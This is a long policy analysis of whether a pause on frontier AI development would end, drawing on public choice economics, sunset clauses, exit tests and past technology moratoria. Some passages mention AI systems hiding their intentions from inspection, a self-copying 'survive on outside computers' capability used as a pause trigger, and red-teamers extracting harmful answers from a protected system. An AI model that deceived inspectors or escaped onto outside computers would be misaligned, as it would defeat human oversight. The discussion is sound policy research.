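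### The transitional gains trap

Anyone who wants to join the taxi trade in the imaginary city has to buy a licence from an existing owner. At an interest rate of 5%, the extra $60,000 a year that a licence brings in is worth $1.2 million, so a licence costs about that much. The first owners, who got theirs from the city for almost nothing, make a fortune when they sell. A driver who borrows $1.2 million to buy one pays $60,000 a year in interest, and so earns no more than a driver in a city without a limit.

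Tullock (1975) used this reasoning in *The Transitional Gains Trap* to explain why many government programmes seem to do so little for the industries they are meant to help. The people now in the industry do no better than normal, but they would lose heavily if the programme ended. If the city abolished its limit, the driver would own a worthless licence and still owe the bank $1.2 million. According to the Manhattan Institute, a real taxi licence in New York City sold for $1.26 million, after prices rose by more than 2,700% between 1975 and 2013.

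In principle, the city could end the limit by buying out the licence holders. Suppose the high fares also discourage trips that would have been worth another $10 a year to each passenger. Ending the limit is then worth $70 million a year to passengers, or $1.4 billion at a 5% discount rate, while the licences are worth $1.2 billion in total. A buyout would leave a net gain of $200 million, but the city would have to raise $1,200 per passenger to end a policy that costs each of them $70 a year.

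Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, concluded that the damage from restrictive licensing is usually irreversible, unlike the damage from most bad economic policies. Ride-hailing apps later got around the licences without cities having to repeal them. The Troy Messenger's *The unintended consequences of Uber* reports that the apps brought fares down to about the level expected without regulation. This helped passengers at the expense of anyone who had recently bought a licence.

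A plain ban on large training runs would create no licences to trade, but permits to run existing frontier models, or quotas of advanced chips, would be much more like taxi licences. Even without permits, shares in a protected company might rise, and a pension fund that bought them at the higher price would lose money when the pause ended. The size of the trap depends on how long buyers expect the protection to last. If everyone were certain the taxi limit would end in a year, a licence would be worth only about $57,000. An expiry date can therefore keep the trap small if people believe the restriction will end on time.

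### Emergencies and uncertain gains

Restrictions often begin in an emergency. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that crises partly explain why American government grew so much in the twentieth century. Government expands suddenly in a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but it stays larger than it would have been at its old growth rate. For example, a government of size 100 that grows by 2% a year reaches about 110 after five years. If a crisis instead pushes it to 150 and it falls back to 125 by the end of those five years, the crisis has added about 15. Economists call this a ratchet, after the device that lets a wheel turn only one way.

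Higgs gives two main reasons why government only partly retreats after a crisis. New agencies and legal precedents outlive the crisis, and people get used to powers that once alarmed them. Econlib's *Government Growth* gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. If a government paused AI development after a serious accident, it might later lift the pause but keep the reporting duties and inspectors, with the support of a public that had come to expect them.

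*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that a majority can reject a reform that would benefit most people, even without lobbying. Suppose 40 of 100 voters work in an industry that the reform will help and 60 in one that it will shrink. Of those 60, 20 will move to the growing industry and gain. In all, 60 people will gain $200 each and 40 will lose $200 each. If everyone knew who would gain, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But if the 60 workers in the shrinking industry don't know which of them will move, each has only a one-in-three chance of gaining, so they vote against the reform and it fails by 60 votes to 40.

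But the workers in the shrinking industry don't know which 20 of them will gain. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining $200 and a two-in-three chance of losing it, an average loss of $67. All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails.

Voters can also make the opposite mistake and adopt a reform that most of them turn out to dislike, but they then find out how they have fared and can repeal it. Voters who reject a reform learn nothing new, so they keep rejecting it, and this asymmetry favours existing policy.

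Once a pause had lasted several years, resuming AI development would be the reform. Many accountants might gain from better AI, but none could be sure of gaining. If only one country had paused, they could look at how accountants were doing in other countries. A worldwide pause would remove that comparison, which is another reason to expect, as Bostrom does, that a broader pause is more likely to become permanent.

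Fernandez and Rodrik also find that voters may reject a reform they would otherwise welcome if they expect it to be short-lived, because retraining for a new job wouldn't be worth the cost. Similarly, if AI companies came out of one pause expecting another soon, they might not spend the money to rebuild their research teams, and development could stay slow long after the law allowed it to speed up.

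### Veto points, blame and money already spent

Political institutions can preserve a rule even if no organised group defends it. A veto point is a person or body that can block a change. Repealing an American statute normally requires agreement from the House, enough senators to end debate, and the president. If each has a 70% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, repeal has about a 34% chance. Imposing a pause by statute would require the same approvals, so veto points protect existing law, whether or not it includes a pause. They offer much less protection to a pause imposed by executive order.

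Officials also have a personal reason to prefer caution. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) describes how the thalidomide disaster changed American drug regulation. Before 1962, the Food and Drug Administration could keep a drug off the market only if it was unsafe. After women who had taken thalidomide during pregnancy, mainly in Europe, gave birth to babies with missing or shortened limbs, Congress also required proof that drugs were effective. An official who approves a drug like thalidomide can expect public hearings about the victims. Delaying a good drug for two years may lead to more deaths, but nobody can name the people it would have saved.

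The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, makes the same point about AI, arguing that strict rules cause hidden losses because some products never appear. An official who lifted an AI pause would risk being blamed for a catastrophe and would get little credit for new medicines. Some of the resulting caution would be sensible, since the catastrophe might be irreversible. The harm from an AI pause might also be easier to see than the harm from slow drug approval, particularly if companies failed or another country developed the medicines first.

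Firms that have already paid to comply with a rule can become less supportive of repealing it. Suppose a rule has forced five companies to spend $50 million each on secure data centres. Repeal won't return the money, but it will let a sixth company compete without spending it. The five may prefer to keep the rule, even if they fought it at first. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026), which argues for deregulation, cites research finding that more heavily regulated industries have fewer start-ups. This effect would matter more for a licensing system than for a plain training ban, because complying with a ban doesn't require expensive equipment.

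### Who would fight over an AI pause

In the taxi example, the restriction helps a few people a lot and costs many people a little. A pause on frontier training would do nearly the opposite. Its main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, would be spread across everyone, including future generations, who can't lobby. Much of the immediate cost would fall on a small number of AI companies, their investors and their suppliers.

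| Group | What a pause on large training runs would do | What the group would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | Stop their next models, but let them keep selling current ones | An early end, unless the rules protect them from rivals |
| Chipmakers and data-centre builders | Reduce their orders | An early end |
| Auditors, inspectors and compliance lawyers | Give them fees and jobs | Continuation |
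| Threatened professions, such as translators | Delay stronger competition, though current models would remain | Continuation |
| Makers of rival technologies, such as conventional software | Give them more time before AI replaces their products | Continuation |
| The wider public | Lower the risk and delay the benefits | Divided and mostly unorganised |

Olson's reasoning therefore predicts strong pressure to end the pause, whether or not AI has become safe.

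Stigler's theory suggests that the leading companies might want to keep a pause that protected their lead. A simple limit on the size of training runs wouldn't protect it, because the leaders would have to stop first while rivals could continue up to the limit, and open developers are only months behind. A system that licensed only two or three companies to train large models would suit the leaders much better, and they would probably defend it.

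The balance of interests would also change over time. In the first year of a pause, AI companies would still have money and staff and would badly want to resume, while the new inspectorate would still be hiring. Ten years later, some of the companies might have closed or moved into other work, and thousands of inspectors, auditors and protected professionals might have built careers around the pause. So the main risk would probably shift from the pause ending too early to it lasting too long.

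### The growth of rules

The White House document measures regulation by counting words such as "must" and "prohibited" in the federal code. The count rose from about 400,000 in 1970 to 1.1 million in 2024, or 1.9% a year. This growth fits the theory, but it doesn't show that old rules are hard to remove, because voters may have wanted more rules as new products and hazards appeared.

The second Trump administration provides a better test, because it set out to remove rules. Its official count was 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory ones in the first eight months of its fiscal 2025 accounts. Yet *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?* (McLaughlin 2026) found that the number of restrictions in the code fell by only 9,751, or 0.87%. At its average growth rate since 1970, the code would regain that many in less than six months.

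Part of the explanation is that many of the actions did little to the code. Only 218 of the 646 affected it at all. In a separate audit, McLaughlin and a colleague found 481 deregulatory rules, of which 162 were repeals and 128 were delays. One rule deleted a section that contained nothing but a cross-reference. The administration had more success in slowing the arrival of new rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The week in regulations* (2026) reports that the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules and notices, shrank from a record 107,261 pages in 2024 to 61,461 in 2025. (The comparison flatters the administration somewhat, because 2024 was its predecessor's busy last year.)

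These figures suggest that existing rules are hard to remove even when a government wants to, although one year is too short to show they are permanent. McLaughlin points out that agencies can change inspections and penalties without changing the text of the rules. A government could likewise leave an AI pause on the books and stop enforcing it, and a count of legal restrictions would not show the change.

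### Tests of the ratchet

Tests of Higgs's thesis give mixed results. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined American federal spending since 1800. Ratchets appeared to follow the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After allowing for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's spending to resemble the last, Holcombe could clearly identify ratchets only for the First World War and the Depression.

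Studies of other countries offer the thesis less support. *Crises and government* (2016) studied financial and economic crises in 70 countries between 1966 and 2010 and found that most estimated effects on government were too small to distinguish from chance. Inflation and currency crises were followed by less regulation over the next ten years. Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, studied slumps in 69 countries and did find that some policies tended to become permanent whichever party governed next. Government and regulation grew more after a slump if the left was in power.

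The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), raises a simpler objection. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. So crises can't be the only cause of government growth, though Higgs doesn't say they are. In History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs complains that economists treat his thesis as a claim about spending alone, when it is also about the government's powers. That is a fair answer to Holcombe's test but a weaker one to the two international studies, which also measured regulation.

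Recessions and currency crises may be a poor guide to what would follow an AI disaster, which could be more like a war. Still, this evidence doesn't justify treating the ratchet as a universal rule, because some crises lead governments to regulate less, even though some emergency measures become permanent.

### How American airlines escaped regulation

The end of American airline regulation in 1978 is a famous problem for public choice theory. The Civil Aeronautics Board had controlled interstate fares and decided which airlines could fly between states. It refused to process applications from new airlines, and even set rules for the size of coach-class seats and the amount of meat in a sandwich. The airlines looked like a textbook case of an industry that had captured its regulator, but Congress deregulated them even though the best organised airlines opposed it.

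*The Politics of Deregulation* (Derthick and Quirk, 1985) attributes this mainly to the "politics of ideas". Economists showed that regulation was raising fares, and politicians used public hearings to expose how the board protected airlines. Reformers such as Alfred Kahn, who became the board's chairman, then loosened the rules before Congress changed the law. Economists could compare regulated fares with fares on flights within a single state, which the board did not control. A 1965 study by Michael Levine, a lawyer trained in economics, showed how low fares were in the unregulated California market (Econlib, 2009).

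McDonnell accepts that ideas mattered but thinks the airlines also had less profit to defend by then. They could not compete on price, so they had competed on meals and frequent flights, which used up much of the profit from high fares. Fuel costs and recession reduced profits further, and by the early 1970s interstate airlines were earning lower returns than manufacturers.

Crandall (1986), in *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*, finds the same pattern across industries. Congress deregulated airlines, whose owners had almost nothing left to lose, and trucking, whose owners stood to lose perhaps $400 million, but not television broadcasting, where licences were enormously valuable. Expected losses to workers did not stop Congress from deregulating trucking over the union's opposition, even though a government agency had predicted that truckers' wages would fall by 21% within five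 years as a result. Crandall suggests that unions had lost much of their influence by then, which is plausible but is an explanation made after the fact.

Congress was also adding safety rules during the same period. Crandall lists major new laws on workplace safety, clean water, drinking water and toxic substances between 1970 and 1976. The rules Congress removed mostly controlled prices and competition, and few people believed cheaper flights would endanger the public. Many people would see ending an AI pause as dangerous, so the airline case probably makes repeal look easier than it would be for an AI pause.

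### What would count against the theory

*Revisionism Revised?*, an article on airline deregulation, objects that interest-group theories can't explain why governments dismantle schemes that still benefit organised groups. It suggests that some bad regulation may just be a mistake. Defenders of these theories can reply that the benefits must have shrunk or the groups weakened, but if they say this after every repeal, the theories no longer predict anything.

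Crandall's version is easier to test, because economists can measure what a group gains from a rule before anyone tries to repeal it. There would be strong evidence against the theory if legislatures often removed rules that were still very profitable to well-organised groups, or if rules with no organised beneficiaries lasted as long as the others.

Olson's reasoning would look weak if an AI pause survived for years against determined lobbying by AI companies, with only a dispersed public supporting it. The transitional gains trap would look less important if a government ended a long-standing system of valuable permits on schedule, despite the permit holders' objections. One case wouldn't settle much, but predictions written down before a pause would be more informative than explanations given after it.

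### The lobby that deployment creates

The same mechanisms protect a technology once people depend on it. Fernandez and Rodrik describe how authoritarian governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opened their economies to trade against the wishes of business. Once the policies took effect, business became their strongest defender. A later comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), suggests that this happens because a reform draws people into the activities it rewards, and they then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it at the start.

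Before a company releases an AI model, a ban on it hurts mainly the company and its investors. Suppose that a year after the release, 10,000 firms each save $100,000 a year by using the model. A ban would then cost them $1 billion a year in total, and each firm would have enough at stake to contact its representatives. Something like this happened in Colorado, which adopted a law requiring the developers and users of some AI systems to guard against harm. The Cato Institute reports that dozens of local small businesses and start-ups took their concerns to the governor and the legislature. A pause would be much harsher than the Colorado law.

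Tullock's trap also creates opposition to a pause. An investor who buys shares in an AI company at a price that assumes rapid growth may earn only an ordinary return if the growth arrives, and will lose heavily if a pause prevents it. As more people invest at such prices, directly or through their pension funds, more people have a reason to oppose a pause.

Delay therefore makes a pause politically harder to achieve, because every year of deployment adds to the opposition. Supporters could reduce that opposition by halting only the training of new models. A firm that uses AI for translation would then lose possible improvements but keep the service it depends on. This narrower pause would not remove the danger if the models already in use were the dangerous ones.

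Large industries don't always manage to stop new restrictions. Congress passed safety and environmental laws in the 1970s even though Americans already depended on cars and chemicals and the manufacturers were well organised. But those laws mostly required companies to make or use their products more safely, and drivers kept their cars. The laws are therefore better evidence that a government can impose safeguards on a popular technology than that it can take the technology away.

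## Expiry dates, exit tests and who decides to end a pause

Veto points protect an existing law only because ending it takes a new decision. A sunset clause removes that protection by ending the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of an AI pause, rather than its opponents, would then need to win votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an even chance of wanting to end a pause, independently of one another. Repeal needs all three, which happens one time in eight. If the pause expires by default, renewal needs all three, so the pause ends seven times in eight, although opinion is exactly the same. Even if each of them is 70% likely to want the pause kept, it lapses about two times in three. (This leaves out veto overrides and the Senate's rules on ending debate.)

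Elbridge Gerry told the first Congress that without an expiry date on an import tax, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal, according to *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007). Gersen separates the cost of passing a law from the cost of defending it afterwards. A three-year law needs little defence, because opponents can save their money for the renewal fight, but supporters must then pass it again to keep it. Opponents at first fight a ten-year law much as they would a permanent one, because its expiry is too far off to wait for. So AI companies might wait out a one-year pause, but they would probably start lobbying against a ten-year pause at once.

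Gersen also thinks that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks. Legislators who act soon after a shock know little and may be badly frightened, and a second vote lets them use what they have learned since. Kysar (2011) disagrees, arguing that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. A second vote lets lawmakers use new evidence, but somebody still has to gather it.

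### What legislatures do when the date arrives

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban, but the extension was an amendment to a bill on gun makers' liability, and the Senate then rejected that bill. No extension became law, so the ban expired that September, even though the 52 senators who voted to extend it could have blocked a repeal.

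The Internet Tax Freedom Act, by contrast, outlasted its original expiry date. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year moratorium on new state taxes on internet access. Gersen notes that by 2003 a senator was already discussing it as a "supposedly temporary law". Congress kept renewing the moratorium, once retroactively after a lapse of about a year, and made it permanent in 2016.

The Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, put expiry dates on some of its new surveillance powers. After a heated debate and a short extension, Congress made most of these powers permanent in March 2006. It repeatedly renewed the rest until they lapsed in 2020.

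Organised support may explain much of the difference. Strong gun owners' groups opposed the weapons ban, while internet providers gained from the tax moratorium and security agencies used the surveillance powers. These cases fit the interest-group theories fairly well, but three famous examples can't establish a rule. If the pattern holds, an AI pause would be most likely to lapse at its first renewal, before it had gained organised defenders.

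An expiry date can also hide part of a measure's cost. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, note that expiry dates cut the projected cost of the 2017 tax law from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics expected Congress to extend the tax cuts anyway, and in 2025 it made most of the expiring income tax cuts permanent. A politician who promised a six-month AI pause while planning to renew it would hide its cost in the same way.

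An expiry date does not reliably win over opponents either. Underhill and Ayres asked 1,639 American adults to read a proposed law with no expiry date, a fixed one, or an expiry that depended on an evaluation. Neither kind of expiry raised support overall. Liberals became more willing to accept conservative laws, but there was no matching effect among conservatives. The study tested members of the public on laws about drug overdoses and health insurance, and earlier research on Congress had suggested that bills with expiry provisions pass more easily. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a date alone would reconcile people to a pause they dislike.

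### The record of routine reviews

Texas has used sunset clauses on a large scale since 1977. State law sets a date on which an agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years (Sunset Advisory Commission, *Report to the 89th Legislature*, 2025). According to the commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, 603 reviews have led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright (7%) and to merge or transfer the work of another 54 (9%). Some bodies are reviewed without being subject to abolition, including nine of the 12 in the latest cycle (Sunset Advisory Commission, *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25*, 2025).

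*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose 2015) collected 505 recent reviews from 11 states. Legislatures let 104 of the boards or laws under review expire, but 79 of those were in Ohio, which reviews an unusual number of small boards and ad hoc committees. In the other ten states, about 11% expired, and Alaska and Connecticut ended nothing in 29 reviews. The paper also cites a comparison of state budgets that found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

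The reviews can work even if legislatures abolish few agencies, since many agencies deserve to continue and legislatures often change the ones they keep. The Texas commission says that 80% of its recommendations since 2001 have become law. But the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank, complains that special interests have used renewal bills, which the legislature treats as "must pass", to enlarge government. Companies could similarly use a bill to renew an AI pause to seek exemptions.

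These figures are a better guide to what would happen to a pause's inspectorate than to the pause itself, because an inspectorate, like a state agency, has staff and clients to defend it. Emergency restrictions are closer to a pause. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a worldwide survey of misinformation rules, finds that expiry dates are uncommon except in measures that governments adopted during the COVID-19 pandemic. These measures make up a substantial share of the 34 rules that governments have since repealed or withdrawn. Expiry dates seem to end restrictions when the emergency has visibly passed, but AI risk may not pass so visibly.

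### A date, a test or a named body

A pause can end on a date, when developers meet a stated condition (an exit test), or when a named person or body decides. International practice offers little guidance on exit tests. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at major arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for declaring its goal met and ending the agreement.

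Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing an AI treaty on criteria that include ease of verification, precedent and accuracy, meaning how well the condition captures whether the danger has fallen. A fixed date scores high on ease of verification and precedent but low on accuracy. Progress in safety research and society's readiness scores high on accuracy, medium on ease of verification and low on precedent.

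The worked example gives a rough idea of what accuracy is worth, where r is the chance that the authorities lift a pause if AI is safe and s is the chance that they lift it if AI is unsafe. If nobody can undo a bad deployment and lifting the pause adds no harm of its own, the pause is worth 8r − 6s. The table also includes a case where unsafe AI causes a loss of 300 instead of 30, which changes the formula to 8r − 60s. The values of r and s are made up.

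| How the pause ends | r | s | Value if unsafe AI costs 30 | Value if unsafe AI costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause: deploy at once | – | – | 4 | −104 |
| A date that nobody extends | 1 | 1 | 2 | −52 |
| A proof that nobody can supply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A strict test | 0.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| A fairly accurate test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| A lenient test | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | −22 |

If a failure would cause the smaller loss, a pause that ends on a fixed date regardless of the evidence is worse than no pause, unless the extra time makes AI safer. Even a lenient exit test is better than a strict one in that case. If a failure would cause the larger loss, the strict test is the best of these options. So people who agree on how well each test works will still disagree about which to use if they disagree about how bad a failure would be.

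Real tests could be quite inaccurate. Bostrom models a developer that tests a system each time safety work has cut its risk of catastrophe by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its remaining risk. If the risk stayed constant, a system with an 80% risk would pass three tests less than 1% of the time, one with a 20% risk 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. A regulator could use such tests to catch the worst systems, but would struggle to distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% risk, and most people would find either intolerable. Bostrom still finds the tests useful, because developers who act on them launch sooner when the results are good and wait longer when they are bad.

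Finke describes a real test with a similar weakness. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. They often succeeded on individual questions, but no one found a way to get harmful answers to all ten questions. When a public challenge opened the system to anyone, several people did so within five days. If passing the first test had been enough to end a pause, the pause would have ended on a result that the public challenge then overturned.

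Leaving the decision to a named body avoids writing a flawed test into law, but it makes r and s depend on the judgement and incentives of the body's members. Finke considers a council of safety experts and expects governments to resist it, because they may weigh mass unemployment against human extinction differently from the council or accept a different level of risk. Finke instead proposes giving a new organisation five years to draft the conditions for relaxing the treaty's limits, which the member states would then have to accept. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

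### The exit terms of actual proposals

The 2023 open letter called for a pause of *at least* six months, though people often describe it as a six-month pause. Nothing in the letter would have ended the pause after six months. The signatories wanted developers and independent experts to use the time to agree on safety protocols, and wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident that the risks would be manageable. They didn't say who would judge that. A company that stopped for six months and then resumed would have met the letter's timetable, but might have resumed before people had that confidence.

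In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions are vague, but a government could set numerical thresholds, such as 80% agreement in a survey of researchers and a majority in a referendum. Finke expects a survey of American and Chinese experts on the risks and the most promising remedies would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

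The statement's conditions for lifting the ban are also necessary but not sufficient. The signatories want the ban to stay until there is consensus and public support, but they don't say it must end then, so a government could keep it after both conditions are met without departing from the text. Supporters could reassure people worried about permanence by saying which evidence would be enough to end the ban. Finke likewise urges AI companies to develop the conditions they already place on releasing models into sufficient conditions for relaxing a treaty.

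Conditional pauses use a test to start the pause as well as to end it. In one version from the 2023 debate, a developer would stop once its model could complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on outside computers, with 80% reliability. It could resume after showing that the associated risks would not arise. Because the pause starts later, safety researchers have more capable models to study, and Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive just after a system with the dangerous abilities exists. Companies also give up nothing until a model reaches the threshold. But the test for ending the pause is much harder to design than the test for starting it, because the developer has to show that the model won't do something dangerous under conditions nobody has tried, while an evaluator only has to see the model do it to start the pause.

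### Why a pause might not end

One of Matthew Barnett's central arguments against pausing was that safety is hard to show. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. A ban might be indefinite from the start, governments might keep extending a temporary one, or they might write rules too strict for anyone to meet. Many people fear that an AI system could hide its intentions even under close inspection, and Barnett knew of no way to prove that a system was not doing so. Barnett expected that, without a breakthrough in understanding how models work internally, developers would fail to provide such proof within six months, and doubted that they would manage it within decades. Fear of a sudden jump in capabilities after the pause could make governments even more reluctant to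 end it.

The range of 10% to 50% is a personal guess, but the argument counts against some real proposals. PauseAI wants a halt until developers can prove they can build AI safely. If "prove" means mathematical proof, the exit test is close to the third row of the table, where r is zero. Developers might pass the test if it requires the sort of evidence that aviation regulators accept for a new aircraft, but supporters of a pause would then have to accept some remaining risk.

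Bostrom adds that even people who want a pause to end may keep postponing its end, like a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. When the launch date comes, the danger is immediate and the benefits are further off, so they choose a later date, then do the same when it comes. This can happen even if nobody is inconsistent. Healthy middle-aged people might reasonably prefer to wait a few decades for safer AI. When those decades have passed, a new group of healthy middle-aged people is in charge and also prefers to wait.

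Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. When a leading developer uses its lead for extra safety work, the rival that catches up may also agree to stop if the case for caution is very clear. But more companies reach the same level over time, and one of them eventually goes ahead. A broader pause leaves fewer competitors outside it, so it is more likely to become permanent.

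Bostrom thinks the risk from a government moratorium would depend partly on the politics behind it. Officials who adopt one for technical reasons are more likely to lift it than politicians who come to power because of hostility to AI. Bostrom considers licensing development once it meets safety standards a better approach in theory, but one that is hard to specify precisely.

A tightly enforced worldwide ban carries the highest risk of becoming permanent, and Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle.

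### Stopping development and approving its return

Carlsmith separates "red-lighting" (stopping dangerous development) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough). Inspectors enforcing a halt mainly need to know where the chips are and what they are used for. To approve a new model, they have to evaluate a detailed safety argument that may reveal the developer's most valuable methods.

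Carlsmith thinks this is manageable within one country. Aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, and they can keep manufacturers' secrets from competitors. It is much harder between rival states. If the United States submitted a model to an international body with Chinese staff, it would expect its methods to reach Beijing, and China would have the same fear about its own models. Leaks could also help secret projects, which would shorten the time the pause could safely last. The countries could share all their methods, which the leading country would strongly oppose, or they could drop the approval process and just stop development. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted verification or more neutral evaluators might provide a middle option, but doesn't claim to have one.

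Rivals could find it easiest to agree on a treaty that only stops development, because it needs less trust at the start. But such a treaty could also be the hardest to end, because its members may put off the question of approval until it is urgent. This is a more specific reason for Bostrom's worry about international bans than institutional inertia.

A long halt may, however, be hard to sustain even if no government wants to lift it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Research would probably slow during a pause, though, and governments could lower their limits as algorithms improved. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition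 could maintain a halt for at least a few years, but doubts that it could for decades. That difficulty and the pressure from companies that want their profits back make a permanent pause look less likely than Barnett's argument suggests, and make it more likely that the pause ends before anyone has solved the safety problem.

If models keep failing a reasonable test because they are dangerous, extending the pause is the right response, and its length isn't evidence of political failure. Carlsmith suggests weighing the benefits of another year of delay against its harms. Suppose safe superintelligence would eliminate the roughly 0.75% yearly risk of death that an average person faces, and a 0.1% yearly risk of some other catastrophe that would destroy humanity's future. Another year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending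 on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks this is quite easy to achieve for the first few years but perhaps not for decades, and warns supporters of restraint against demanding formal proof or near-total consensus. Under this rule, a pause could end while substantial danger remained if more waiting had stopped reducing it, which many supporters of a ban would find hard to accept.

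### A draft clause and its weak points

A law could combine a date, a test, a vote and a gradual return. Suppose a country limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations on these terms:

1. The limit lapses after three years unless the legislature renews it, for no more than two years at a time.
2. An independent safety board has to publish an exit test within the first year.
3. If a developer passes the test, the board raises that developer's limit tenfold.
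4. After a further year without a serious incident, and another pass, the board raises the limit tenfold again.

If the expiry date arrived while every model was still failing the test, the limit would vanish all at once, without any of the gradual steps. Finke points out that companies confident of expiry would also use the time beforehand to prepare for a burst of development. A safer draft would raise the limit by one step on the expiry date instead of removing it, but opponents might fairly say that this was no longer much of a sunset clause.

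The board might miss its deadline, or write a test that nobody can pass. Like the officials who approve drugs, its members would have more to fear from leniency than from delay. If the test is weak, however, developers with billions of dollars at stake will train their models to pass it. The board could keep some of its questions secret and replace them often, though developers would then be less sure what they had to achieve.

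AI-related incidents are common enough that the second increase might never come unless the clause defined "serious" narrowly. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 of them in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose. And a year without serious incidents involving existing models is weak evidence that much stronger ones would be safe.

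The renewal vote depends on what else is in the bill. Legislators might attach the renewal to an unpopular measure and lose it, as the Senate did with the weapons ban, or attach it to a budget that has to pass, and so renew the pause without much thought. Two-year renewals could continue indefinitely. Allowing only one renewal would guarantee that the pause ends, even if the danger had grown.

Raising the limit in stages depends on danger growing fairly smoothly with the size of a training run. It might not, and a tenfold increase could be enough to produce the ability that the law was meant to prevent. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after three years a run at the original limit would be equivalent to one 27 times larger at the start, so the first tenfold increase would allow a 270-fold jump. The board could lower the legal limit each year to compensate, if it could measure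 the improvement.

Carlsmith prefers repeated approvals of this kind to a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. Repeated approvals let the board stop after any step, but this helps much less if developers publish the weights of each new model as soon as they finish training it. The clause would need a fifth term requiring developers to keep any model above the original limit on their own computers until the board had seen how it behaved in use.

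## What became of earlier moratoria on technology

Past halts on technology had simpler terms than that draft clause, often just a deadline, a promised review or a round of talks. The table compares eight. The first six began as temporary measures. Governments have recently moved to undo the last two, which give some idea of what comes back when a long restriction ends, although nobody presented them as pauses.

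| Halt | Start | Intended length | Condition for ending | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | Until a conference met | Experts assess the hazards and agree on containment | Most work resumed after February 1975; federal guidelines followed in June 1976 |
| US funding of some gain-of-function research | October 2014 | Under a year | The government adopts a policy | Lifted in December 2017; new suspension in May 2025 |
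| American, British and Soviet nuclear tests | November 1958 | One year at first | A test-ban treaty | Soviet tests ended it in September 1961 |
| Commercial whaling | 1985/86 season | Assessment due by 1990 | New catch limits, by a three-quarters vote | Still in force after the commission's 2024 meeting |
| Germany's oldest reactors | March 2011 | Three months | A safety review | None restarted; the last German reactors closed in 2023 |
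| Human cloning in California | 1997 | Five years | An expiry date | Permanent ban in 2002 |
| US overland supersonic flight | 1973 | No end date | None | Repeal ordered in 2025 and proposed in 2026 |
| Nuclear power in Belgium | 2003 | No end date | None | Repealed in 2025 |

### Recombinant DNA and dangerous viruses

Recombinant DNA research joins genes from different organisms. In April 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and a few colleagues met at MIT to discuss its dangers, and in July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes these as work with animal tumour viruses and work that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The halt was to last until an international conference had assessed the hazards and scientists had ways to contain them. Many scientists protested, but according to the National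 Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the halt.

The conference met seven months later at Asilomar in California. The participants agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

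The field lost very little during the halt, which covered only a few kinds of experiment, so laboratories kept their staff and carried on with everything else. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force, and one of the inventors helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The scientists who wanted to resume also wrote most of the terms for resuming. That made the halt easy to end, perhaps too easy, although the safety record since suggests they judged the risk about right.

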